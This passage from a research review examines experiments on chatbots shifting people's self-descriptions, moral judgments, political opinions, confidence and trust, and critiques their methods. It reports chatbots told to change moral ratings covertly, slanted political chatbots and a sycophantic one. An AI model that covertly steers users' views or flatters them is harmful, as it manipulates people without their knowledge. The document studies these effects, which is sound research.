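Comparing averages can also miss a change. In the third phase, the AI groups' average priorities were close to those of the fixed-text group, but their participants had become more alike in how sharply they distinguished between important and unimportant values, though not in which values they put first. A mismatched assistant could similarly make some people more ambitious and others more devoted to their families without changing the average.

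### People's descriptions of their own personality

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, found a similar short-term change in how people described their personalities. They asked 92 American adults to rate themselves on 20 traits, from 0 to 100 per cent, before and after one conversation with GPT-4o that lasted about nine minutes on average. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers to get its profile.

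Participants who discussed personal topics moved closer to that profile. Their total distance from it across all the traits fell from 4.19 to 3.83, out of a maximum of 20. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant, but the movement was tiny, at about 1.8 points out of 100 per trait after personal conversations and 0.8 after impersonal ones. Participants' ratings changed by almost 8 points per trait on average, mostly in no consistent direction, so the AI's influence was small compared with the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

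Asking people whether they had changed wouldn't have revealed the shift, since 72 per cent of the personal-topic group noticed no change in how they saw themselves. The result still gives some reason to expect the woman's conversations about her day to influence her more than questions about recipes would. But the shifts were in personality traits, not values, and the researchers describe them as short-term. They also gave everyone the same AI with its default personality, so the experiment did not deliberately vary the mismatch between person and AI. Participants who started further from the AI's profile did not move significantly more toward it.

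### Moral judgments two weeks after a conversation

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the most striking claim of a lasting effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people, mainly students, at the University of Hong Kong and showed each person eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After first rating an act, they talked for five minutes with a chatbot based on Doubao, a Chinese language model, and then rated the act again. Forty-seven of them gave a third rating 14 to 16 days later.

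For four of the scenarios, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating, mostly through questions and comparisons, without revealing its aim. For instance, it could bring up foreseeable harm to make the participant stricter, or the pressure the person in the scenario was under to make the participant more lenient. For the other four scenarios, a control chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

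The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot argued for one or the other at random. Many participants never gave a rating that led the chatbot to argue for a stricter view, so the analysis of both directions included only 26 people. A second analysis compared leniency with the control among all 47 participants.

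| Average immorality rating | People | First | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control conversation | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency, larger analysis | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversation, larger analysis | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

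Both kinds of persuasion moved ratings significantly in the intended direction, and the ratings had not moved back two weeks later. The control ratings did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues conclude that short conversations with a chatbot can change people's moral values for at least two weeks.

Despite the paper's title, the ratings are closer to attitudes than to values, because each concerns one particular act. Someone who cares as much about fairness as before can still become more forgiving of a manager who promotes a relative. If the chatbot had changed a broad value, related judgments should have changed too. The researchers also asked how severely the person in each scenario should be punished, and those answers changed only weakly and inconsistently. They suggest this is because they told the chatbot to target ratings of immorality, an explanation that also implies its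 influence was narrow.

The control conversations were about unrelated topics, so some of the change could also come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, which might moderate extreme first reactions. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same scenario without arguing for a view.

The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. The largest *d* for the stricter direction after two weeks is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. Both are much larger than the 0.95 given by the usual calculation, which divides the rise in the average rating over the two weeks (1.48 points) by the combined standard deviation of the two sets of ratings (about 1.56). Formulas for repeated ratings differ, which may explain part of the gap. The same calculation for the ratings straight after the conversation also gives 0.95, so by this measure the effect did not grow over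 the two weeks, although the abstract states that it became stronger. The paper's own tests found no significant difference between the second and third ratings in either direction.

### How regression to the mean can look like persuasion

The chatbot always argued against the participant's first rating, so it pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Regression to the mean would move them in the same directions. A very high first rating is partly due to chance, since the participant may have misread the scenario or been in a harsh mood, and her next rating will tend to be closer to average.

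The size of this effect depends on the retest correlation, *r*, which measures how well people's first ratings predict their second ones when nobody influences them. If the average and the spread of the ratings stay the same, then

expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

Teng and colleagues don't report a retest correlation for these ratings, so the following figures are assumptions. With an average of 5.5 and a correlation of 0.8, a first rating of 7.5 would lead to an expected second rating of

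5.5 + 0.8 × (7.5 − 5.5) = 7.1

That is almost exactly what happened when the chatbot argued for leniency and ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10. On these assumptions, its arguments for leniency may have had no effect.

The stricter direction is different. A first rating of 3.19 would be expected to rise to

5.5 + 0.8 × (3.19 − 5.5) = 3.65

The observed average was 4.44, so the conversation could explain the remaining rise of about 0.8 points. Regression could explain the whole rise only if the correlation were as low as 0.46. The assumed correlation matters more for leniency. If it were 0.9, regression would explain only about half of the fall to 7.10.

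The average in the control condition stayed at 5.4, but individual ratings may still have changed. The average combines scenarios that people first rated high with ones they first rated low, so falls in the high ratings could cancel out rises in the low ones.

The same problem affects the researchers' overall measure of persuasion. For the persuasive conversations, they counted any movement in the chatbot's intended direction as positive and divided it by the first rating. If the chatbot argued for a lower rating, a fall from 8 to 7 scored +0.125. For the control conversations, they counted only increases as positive, so the same fall scored −0.125. Regression to the mean would raise the persuasion score, while rises and falls would partly cancel out in the control score, so the two scores could differ even if the chatbot had no influence.

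Teng and colleagues tested for regression in their supplement. They split the control scenarios by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5, and compared each set with scenarios first rated on the same side of 5 where the chatbot had argued against the rating. Straight after the conversations, the ratings that the chatbot had argued against had changed significantly, but the ratings in both control sets had not. This is good evidence that regression does not explain all of the immediate change. That conclusion is also plausible because people can often remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, which would make the correlation higher than 0.8. The evidence is weaker for leniency, where the difference from the control was only just significant (p = 0.045, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

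The two-week result is less convincing. Control scenarios that people had first rated above 5 were rated significantly lower the third time than the second, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the same pattern could occur if the effect had disappeared, as an example with invented figures shows.

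| | First | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Control conversation | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

Here the control ratings fall by 0.5 points between the second and third measurements and the other ratings by 0.1, but both end up at 6.9. The chatbot has only brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the third in both sets, but Teng and colleagues don't report that comparison. For the stricter direction, the difference between the sets over those two weeks was not significant, and the degrees of freedom suggest that the test included only 19 people.

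There is reasonable evidence that the chatbot immediately made some people's judgments stricter, but much weaker evidence that it had a lasting effect in either direction. The researchers note that in an earlier study, people's conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days, and they suggest that influence from AI may last longer. Regression to the mean could instead explain some of that persistence, since a rating that was extreme by chance is unlikely to return to that extreme later.

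The researchers could have avoided most of this simply by choosing the chatbot's direction at random, whatever a person's first rating. Some people who rated an act 8 would then have heard arguments for leniency, and others arguments for an even stricter view. Regression to the mean would have affected both groups equally, so any difference between them would have come from the arguments.

### Regression in an experiment on value mismatch

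Regression is a particular risk in an experiment like the woman's, because researchers would recruit people with unusually strong priorities. Suppose the average centred score for achievement is −0.5 in the general population and −1.5 among the people they select as family-first. If the retest correlation over two months is 0.7, the expected score at the end, without any influence, is

−0.5 + 0.7 × (−1.5 + 0.5) = −1.2

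Achievement appears to have become 0.3 points more important, which is close to the smallest shift that Rahman and colleagues found. Without a control arm, researchers would attribute this apparent change to the assistant.

Random assignment solves this if both arms consist of family-first people and the researchers compare the two arms' achievement scores. Scores should rise by about 0.3 in both arms, so only a difference between the arms would be evidence of influence.

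But even a randomised experiment can mislead if the outcome is how far each participant has moved toward their own assistant. Suppose the achievement-minded assistant scores +1.0 for achievement and the family-minded one scores −1.5, and participants' scores rise from −1.5 to −1.2 through regression to the mean alone. Participants in the mismatched arm get 0.3 points closer to their assistant (from 2.5 points away to 2.2), while those in the matched arm get 0.3 points further from theirs (from 0 to 0.3). The mismatched assistant would seem to have moved people's values toward its own, and the matched one to have moved them away, although neither had any effect. Researchers should therefore use the same outcome in both arms, such as the importance of achievement minus the importance of benevolence. Li and colleagues also measured distance from the AI, but all their participants talked with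 the same AI, so regression should have affected both topic groups in much the same way.

Researchers can also reduce the problem before the experiment begins by using one survey to select people and a second, a week or two later, to measure their starting values. Most people whose first answers were extreme by chance will give more typical answers the second time.

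## Testing whether opinions move toward the AI or away from it

Most experiments on AI influence measure opinions on a single issue, such as gun control or defence spending, because one opinion is much easier to study than a person's values. Participants can report an opinion in seconds, and researchers can tell a chatbot exactly which side to take. A ten-minute conversation could plausibly change an opinion, but values usually change too slowly for that.

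However, a changed opinion is only weak evidence of a changed value. If the woman who puts family first stops believing that adult children should live near their ageing parents, she may now rank achievement higher among her values, or she may just have learned that good home care is available where her mother lives.

Asking about issues the chatbot never raised can help show whether a broad value has changed, because such a change should affect other opinions that depend on it. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had chatbots argue about US defence spending, but also asked participants about spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment. Only the answers on defence differed significantly between the groups. If the conversations had made people care more about security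 in general, support for spending on national security should probably have risen too, so the chatbots seem to have changed only opinions about the defence budget.

### Assimilation, backfire and loss of certainty

A person's opinion can move toward the AI's position (assimilation) or away from it (backfire). A person can also stay on the same side but become less certain.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, express the direction of movement in a formula. Participants rate a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtract 50, so that the sign shows which side a person is on and the distance from zero shows how strongly. Then

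belief shift = *a* × (later rating − earlier rating)

where *a* is +1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. A positive shift is movement toward the AI. Someone who goes from −40 to −15 while the AI supports the statement has a shift of +25, although she still disagrees with it. Wu and colleagues call this weakening. On a scale like theirs, assimilation and loss of certainty can look identical, so it is better to ask separately how confident people are.

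In this invented example, an assistant argues that people should put their careers first in their twenties. Four users rate their agreement and their confidence from 0 to 100.

| User | Agreement before | Agreement after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Assimilation |
| Ben | 30 | 20 | 70 | 75 | Backfire |
| Carla | 25 | 15 | 70 | 75 | Backfire |
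| Dev | 30 | 30 | 80 | 55 | Loss of certainty |

Suppose four people's agreement changes by +20, −10, −10 and 0 after they talk with the assistant. The average change is zero, so a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the assistant had no effect, although three of the four people changed their answers.

But ordinary inconsistency in people's answers can produce the same pattern. To show that an AI repels people, researchers need to find more movement away from it than similar people show in a comparison arm. They can also compare the spread of the changes, which should usually be wider for an AI that attracts some users and repels others than for a neutral one, even if the averages are equal.

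### Backfire in the defence-spending experiment

Wise and colleagues recruited 514 Americans and analysed the answers of 336. The other 178 had connection problems, sent fewer than the required six messages or didn't finish the survey. Participants rated their views on defence spending from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (increase substantially) before and after talking with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral chatbot, one that argued for cuts or one that argued for increases.

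Ratings fell by an average of 0.25 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.44 with the one that argued for cuts, and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for increases. The 0.43-point gap between the pro-increase and neutral chatbots was statistically significant (about 0.39 standard deviations). The researchers write in their summary that both persuasive chatbots produced significant shifts compared with the neutral one, but their test of the pro-cuts chatbot found no significant difference (p = 0.41).

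The researchers also attribute the shifts to the way the chatbots framed values, but this design can't establish that. They told both persuasive chatbots to convince the user and to appeal to fiscal conservatism, and told the neutral one not to persuade anybody. The chatbots therefore differed in which side they took and whether they argued for it, but hardly at all in the value they were told to appeal to. The researchers also inferred participants' values from how liberal or conservative they said they were, so the experiment tested political disagreement without measuring whether the chatbot's values differed from the participant's.

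Wise and colleagues claim that disagreement backfired. They report that a third of conservatives resisted the pro-cuts chatbot and more than half of liberals resisted the pro-increase one, "reinforcing rather than relaxing their positions." Readers can use the paper's counts to compare these shares with those in the neutral arm.

| Change in rating | With the neutral chatbot | With the chatbot opposed to their politics |
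|---|---|---|
| Liberals who moved toward higher spending | 9 of 68 (13%) | 23 of 62 (37%) |
| Liberals who moved toward lower spending | 9 of 68 (13%) | 7 of 62 (11%) |
| Conservatives who moved toward lower spending | 6 of 35 (17%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Conservatives who moved toward higher spending | 9 of 35 (26%) | 12 of 35 (34%) |

A third of the conservatives, 12 people, wanted more spending after hearing arguments for less, and Wise and colleagues count them as cases of backfire. But 9 of 35 also raised their ratings after a neutral conversation, and none of them are recorded as backfire. A difference of three people is well within chance. The study would have needed about 450 conservatives in each arm to reliably detect a real difference of that size.

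The result for liberals is weaker still. The "more than half" are 32 people whose ratings didn't change. Only seven moved away from the pro-increase chatbot, a slightly smaller share than lowered their ratings in the neutral arm. Many had little room to go lower, since 46 of the 62 had started at 3 or below. Another 37 per cent moved toward the chatbot, even though it opposed their politics. That is nearly three times the share in the neutral arm, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

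The changes varied about as much with the pro-cuts chatbot (standard deviation 1.14) and the pro-increase one (1.10) as with the neutral one (1.14), so their spread doesn't suggest that the averages hide movement in both directions either.

Wise and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They asked in advance whether backfire might occur, but answered from counts and from reading the conversations, without testing the counts against the neutral arm. Some conversations were heated. One liberal asked the chatbot how many times the country needed to be able to destroy the world. Her question shows strong disagreement, but she may have disagreed just as strongly before the chatbot said anything.

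The experiment could still have missed some backfire, because the analysis excludes people who sent fewer than six messages, and those who strongly disliked their chatbot may have quit before then. It provides reasonable evidence of assimilation among liberals and no good evidence of backfire in either group.

### People who moved toward an AI from the other side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues ran a similar test with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, without mentioning that it might be biased. A pilot study had suggested that 300 people would be enough to detect a small-to-medium effect.

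In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure political topics, one that liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law on trade in wildlife), and one that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. The researchers measured opinions on a seven-point scale before and after. Compared with Democrats who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the conservative one became more favourable to the conservative topics and less favourable to the liberal ones. Their odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high on the conservative topics and 4.2 times as high on the liberal ones (regression coefficients of 0.98 and 1.44). Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less favourable to the conservative topics, but no more favourable to the liberal ones.

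That last result may reflect the comparison with the neutral chatbot, which had already made both Republicans and Democrats more favourable to the liberal topics. This left the liberal chatbot little room to shift their opinions further.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then decided.

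| Average change in share of the budget | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

These changes are measured from participants' own first budgets. Among Democrats, the changes to education and veterans differed significantly from those with the neutral chatbot, as did the changes to education and public safety among Republicans. Each party's largest changes came from the opposing chatbot, probably because people who already agreed with a chatbot had less to change. This contradicts Fisher and colleagues' discussion, which says that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics.

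The budget task is closer to a value mismatch than the defence experiment is. The researchers analysed the conversations and found no significant difference in the three chatbots' persuasion techniques, but clear differences in the considerations they emphasised. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality. The woman's assistant does much the same when it brings up her career. However, the researchers did not measure the participants' values or the chatbots', and they measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

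In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 54 per cent of people who talked with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. The researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People also weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

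A text can have a similar effect without any conversation. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. All were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

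| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant, though small. The default result is another sign that an ordinary chatbot isn't a neutral control.

The liberal version moved conservative readers by 0.19 points, about as much as it moved liberals. The conservative version moved conservatives by 0.17 points but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals, and a further analysis strongly supported there being no effect on liberals. So when readers' politics clashed with the text, they either moved toward it or stayed where they were. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have written a less effective conservative text because the instructions went against its own leanings. If so, the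 model's writing could explain the difference between liberal and conservative readers more than anything about the readers themselves.

Shu and colleagues measured opinions only after the reading. Random assignment makes the averages comparable, but these data can't show which individuals changed their opinions, or whether some readers within a political group moved away while others moved closer.

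People who disagree with an AI also tend to move toward its position when it openly tries to persuade them. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which a bot argued against participants' views, and their attitudes moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the bot's arguments. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* covers a *Nature* study in which voters moved toward a candidate they had opposed after a short exchange with a bot that favoured that candidate.

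### Losing confidence without changing sides

People can keep their opinion and still become less sure of it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people. The researchers preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Some participants discussed issues such as housing or immigration with GPT-4, which tried to either strengthen or weaken their views, while others had a non-political conversation with it. The attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, but the attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

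In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik appear to describe the same experiment more cautiously. They put the average loss of confidence at about 4 percentage points, call the effects modest, and conclude only that GPT-4 reduced confidence "more reliably" than it increased it. They report that 1,293 people took both surveys, 10 to 21 days apart. If the two abstracts do describe one experiment, about a third of the original participants are missing from the later survey, and the estimate of the lasting effect depends on whether similar people dropped out of each arm.

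The abstracts also describe the control differently. In the first, the control group had a non-political conversation, while in the second, GPT-4 engaged neutrally with participants' views. Only the neutral conversation would control for the effect of discussing the issue.

An average loss of 4 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure or that a few people lost a lot of confidence, as Dev did in the invented example. The second possibility would matter more for the woman. If she became much less sure that she should stay near her mother, she might take a job elsewhere without ever deciding that her career came first. But she could still be as devoted to her mother as before while doubting that living nearby is the best way to care for her.

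AI can also strengthen views. Rathje and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people about 4 points more certain, and in the Nature study, bots that favoured a voter's own candidate strengthened that preference. Findings may differ partly because of the scale. Someone who is 95 per cent confident can lose far more confidence than she can gain, so an experiment on issues people already feel sure about will detect weakening more easily than strengthening.

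### Why the results differ

People need an opinion before they can defend it, but most of Fisher and colleagues' participants began the first task by asking the chatbot what the topic was. Their experiment therefore shows how an AI shapes new opinions but provides little evidence on whether firm ones harden. Giving everybody a well-known issue only partly solves this, because theories of hardening apply only to people who care about the issue. *The Fairest Test*, an essay on experimental design, points out that the participants will include some people who care deeply and others who don't care at all.

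In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans choose an issue that mattered to them and describe their position. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which presented itself as a supporter of their party or the other one. In each case, it was assigned either to agree or to disagree with the participant, making four arms. Participants' positions barely changed in any arm, so the chatbots that disagreed neither persuaded them nor hardened their views.

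Participants' views of other people did change, which measuring only their own positions would not have shown. Those whose chatbot claimed to support their party but disagreed with them felt, on average, 2.28 points less warmth toward that party than those whose chatbot shared both their party and their view. They also thought the party's members were further from them on the issue, and this was the only effect still detectable at least a month later.

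Kim and colleagues measured those positions by showing people a summary of what they had just written, letting them correct it, and asking how much they agreed with it. Most people probably started near the top of the scale, so their scores could hardly have risen even if their views had hardened. The scores had plenty of room to fall, however, so the finding that the disagreeing chatbots didn't persuade people is more informative than the finding that they didn't harden people's views.

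Tone, as well as the issue, may affect whether people's opinions harden. Velez and Liu's *Confronting Core Issues* also tested the issues people cared about most, using GPT-3 to write arguments against each person's position. It notes that earlier studies have rarely observed hardening. Wippell's *What Drives Polarization*, a summary of their work, concludes that the way someone argues matters too. Kim and colleagues told their chatbots to stay civil, so their result may not apply to an AI that insults its users. The woman's assistant is polite, which makes backfire less likely.

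Participants' role in the conversation can also change the result. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people defended their real opinion against an AI, while others argued against their real opinion and the AI defended it. The first group's opinions softened more. The researchers suspect that people in the second group saw little reason to reconsider when a knowledgeable-sounding chatbot was arguing for what they already believed. Both groups heard arguments on both sides, but the AI's arguments seem to have influenced people more than their own did.

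Some apparent backfire is a measurement problem. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading a response from an AI. They moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3 per cent of cases, but away from the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2 per cent. Misreadings therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent backfire. Nobody answered twice without seeing an AI response, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the remainder.

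Using only one question adds to the problem. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, an attempt to replicate an earlier backfire result, replaced single questions with sets of several because single questions are often unreliable and have contributed to findings of backfire. Wise and colleagues used one question with eight possible answers, so a slip of one point was enough for a participant to count as a case of backfire. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* raises demand effects as another possible cause. A participant who guesses that a chatbot is supposed to change her mind may exaggerate her answer to show that it hasn't.

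The experiments suggest that people usually move a little toward an AI that opposes them when the issue is new to them or they have no strong view, and stay roughly where they are when they have chosen an issue they care about. Some people may move away from the AI, but none of these experiments shows this convincingly. The effect on people's confidence is less clear because few of the experiments measured it separately from opinion.

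The woman probably has both kinds of opinion. She has thought about her duty to her mother for years, but may never have considered whether evenings are for rest or for getting ahead. Her assistant could change her mind about evenings long before it affects what she thinks she owes her mother, if it ever does. An experiment on value mismatch should include both kinds of issue, with several questions on each, and ask participants before the first conversation how important each issue is to them. It should also include a few issues that the assistant never discusses. If opinions on those issues also move toward achievement, and move further than in the matched arm, that would be much better evidence that values have changed than any shift in opinion about the management course.

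## Measuring trust in an AI with different values

After two months, the woman who puts family first might say that her assistant is excellent at finding courses but isn't on her side. If researchers asked her only whether she trusts it, they couldn't tell which belief her answer reflected.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills it needs, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Researchers can also ask how willing people are to follow an assistant's advice, and observe whether they follow it.

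| What researchers measure | Typical method | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in its competence | Ratings of words such as "capable" and "dependable" | She thinks it finds good courses |
| Belief in its good intentions | Ratings of phrases such as "has integrity" and "has goodwill" | She thinks it isn't on her side |
| Willingness to follow it | Questions about what she would let it do | She would let it write to her boss but not to her mother |
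| Observed reliance | Her choices before and after its advice, or how much of its text she keeps | She sends her boss an email it drafted |

The ratings in the first two rows come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments on sycophancy. It has four items for performance and six for morality. Shorter questionnaires can fail to separate beliefs about performance from beliefs about morality. The Short Trust in Automation Scale, for instance, asks people how much they agree that they are confident in the chatbot, that it is reliable and that they can trust it. The woman could agree with all three statements if she was thinking of its spelling but disagree if she was thinking of its priorities.

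The trust people report in an agent can also differ from how much they rely on it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on human-like agents, describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but did not rely more on its advice.

### Willingness to use an AI and actual reliance

How willing people are to use an AI depends on how much they would be letting it do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured and based its reasons on those values. The second recommended the same option but appealed to the opposing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended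 the other option.

When participants chose which adviser to ask for advice, they picked the one with matching reasons but the opposite recommendation 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent of the time. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. They chose no adviser 12 per cent of the time when the choice was about a consultation, and 38 per cent of the time when it was about letting an adviser act on their behalf.

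The researchers inferred the favoured option from questionnaire scores, so some participants may have preferred the other one. That could partly explain why the adviser that recommended that option did well. The study also had no adviser that was mismatched in both its reasons and its recommendations, as the woman's assistant often is. But the study's questions about consulting, drafting and acting would suit her experiment, especially if researchers asked them separately about work and family.

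To measure reliance, researchers record a person's choice before and after the advice. For a choice expressed as a number,

reliance = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

If a woman plans to study for 2 hours a week, an AI assistant recommends 6 and she settles on 3, she has moved a quarter of the way towards its recommendation, so her reliance is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25. For writing tasks, researchers can measure how much of the AI's text people keep, as Gao and colleagues did after showing people an AI's values.

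When people choose between two options, researchers can count how often they switch to the AI's recommendation, but the result depends on which decisions are counted. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave people dilemmas about allocating kidneys, with recommendations from an AI whose ethical values were similar to theirs, recommendations from an AI whose values were dissimilar, or no recommendations. The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on people's decisions. But when a person and the AI disagreed, the person was more likely to switch if the AI's values were similar.

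Both results can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over 100 decisions, the dissimilar AI disagrees with people 60 times and they switch in 20 per cent of those cases, so it changes 12 decisions. The similar AI disagrees 20 times and people switch in 30 per cent of those cases, so it changes 6. People are less likely to switch when the dissimilar AI disagrees with them, but it changes twice as many decisions because it disagrees more often.

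Even the rate of switching may not reflect trust alone. An AI with similar values will probably disagree with a person mostly on close calls, where switching is easy. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing how people respond when both AIs give the same advice on the same dilemma.

### When lower trust is the right response

If the woman trusts the mismatched assistant less, that isn't necessarily a harm. The assistant gives her family less weight than she does, so she has good reason to discount its advice about Sunday lunch. Hegemann and colleagues point out that people can trust a system that pursues outcomes they wouldn't endorse. High trust in the mismatched assistant might therefore be more worrying than low trust.

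A person may have reason to doubt family advice from an assistant whose values differ from hers, but not the course dates it gives her. Researchers can test whether people make this distinction by asking about their trust in facts and in family advice separately. Suppose one participant assigned to such an assistant rates her trust at 68 out of 100 for facts and 46 for family advice, while another gives 57 for both. Both average 57, but only the first trusts the assistant less on family advice, where its values matter most.

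Trust also depends on the stakes. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulated how a person's trust in a robot would develop over a dangerous mission. When the person and the robot had different values, trust stayed high if the danger was low but fell if it was high. Even when both were extremely cautious, trust was generally very low, because the robot's caution seemed excessive at lower levels of danger. These results are predictions from a model of human trust, not observations of people. Still, they suggest that an experiment limited to dinner plans and shopping lists could miss an effect that would appear when the woman discusses a job offer.

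### An early test of value similarity

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, were among the first to build AI agents around each participant's values. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and kept the 89 who passed an attention check, all aged 22 to 32. They used a version of Schwartz's questionnaire to rank ten values for each person. Each participant then met five agents. One promoted the person's two most important values, another the values ranked third and fourth, and so on down to the two least important.

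The agents advised participants on an imaginary hostage rescue. All five reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, and each then added advice that expressed its own values. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction let participants choose their equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper over to the police. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

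The manipulation failed. Participants rated the agents built on their third to sixth most important values as more similar to themselves than the agent built on their top two. The researchers suspect the scenario was partly responsible, because security matters more than self-direction when someone is trying to save a hostage. Participants may also have read different values into the advice than the researchers intended.

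Mehrotra and colleagues therefore compared participants' ratings instead of using the five designed levels of similarity. Perceived value similarity correlated with trust (0.46), belief in the agent's benevolence (0.47) and willingness to rely on it (0.37). When choosing an agent to take into the building, more than 72 per cent of participants picked the one they had rated highest for similarity and trust.

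The researchers concluded that value similarity increases trust, but without the manipulation, they had only a correlation between how similar participants thought an agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it. Some of that correlation may reflect how people use rating scales. The 89 participants gave about 436 pairs of ratings, and those who rate everything generously would score high on both similarity and trust, even if they saw no difference between the agents. Comparing each rating with that person's own average would remove this problem.

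### Perceived similarity may be a result of trust

Even without generous raters, the correlation wouldn't show whether trust or the perception of shared values came first. Siegrist and colleagues' survey has the same weakness. Participants gave both ratings after reading the agent's advice, so they may have decided that an agent shared their values because its advice seemed trustworthy. Clear writing could also have raised both ratings without either affecting the other.

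In another invented example, trust averages 60 out of 100 in both the matched and the mismatched arm. Within each arm, the half of participants who think the assistant is like them give it an average trust rating of 75, and the other half give it 45. Perceived similarity strongly predicts trust, but changing the assistant's values does not affect average trust.

The main result should be the comparison between randomly assigned groups, with perceived similarity used to check whether participants noticed the difference in values. Asking about similarity before trust doesn't show which one influenced the other, because people form both impressions during the same conversation. Adding perceived similarity to the statistical analysis doesn't show that it explains the effect of the mismatch either, because those perceptions weren't randomly assigned.

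Researchers could also test the reverse, whether an assistant's competence affects how similar people think its values are to their own. They could give two groups assistants with the same values, have one assistant make small mistakes, such as getting course dates wrong, and compare how similar each group thinks the assistant's values are to their own. To test whether perceived similarity affects trust, they could give everyone the same assistant but tell only some participants, chosen at random, that its priorities are similar to theirs. Those participants might report more trust because they guess that the researchers expect it (a demand effect), so it would be useful to also measure how much people rely on the assistant.

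### Shared opinions and shared personality

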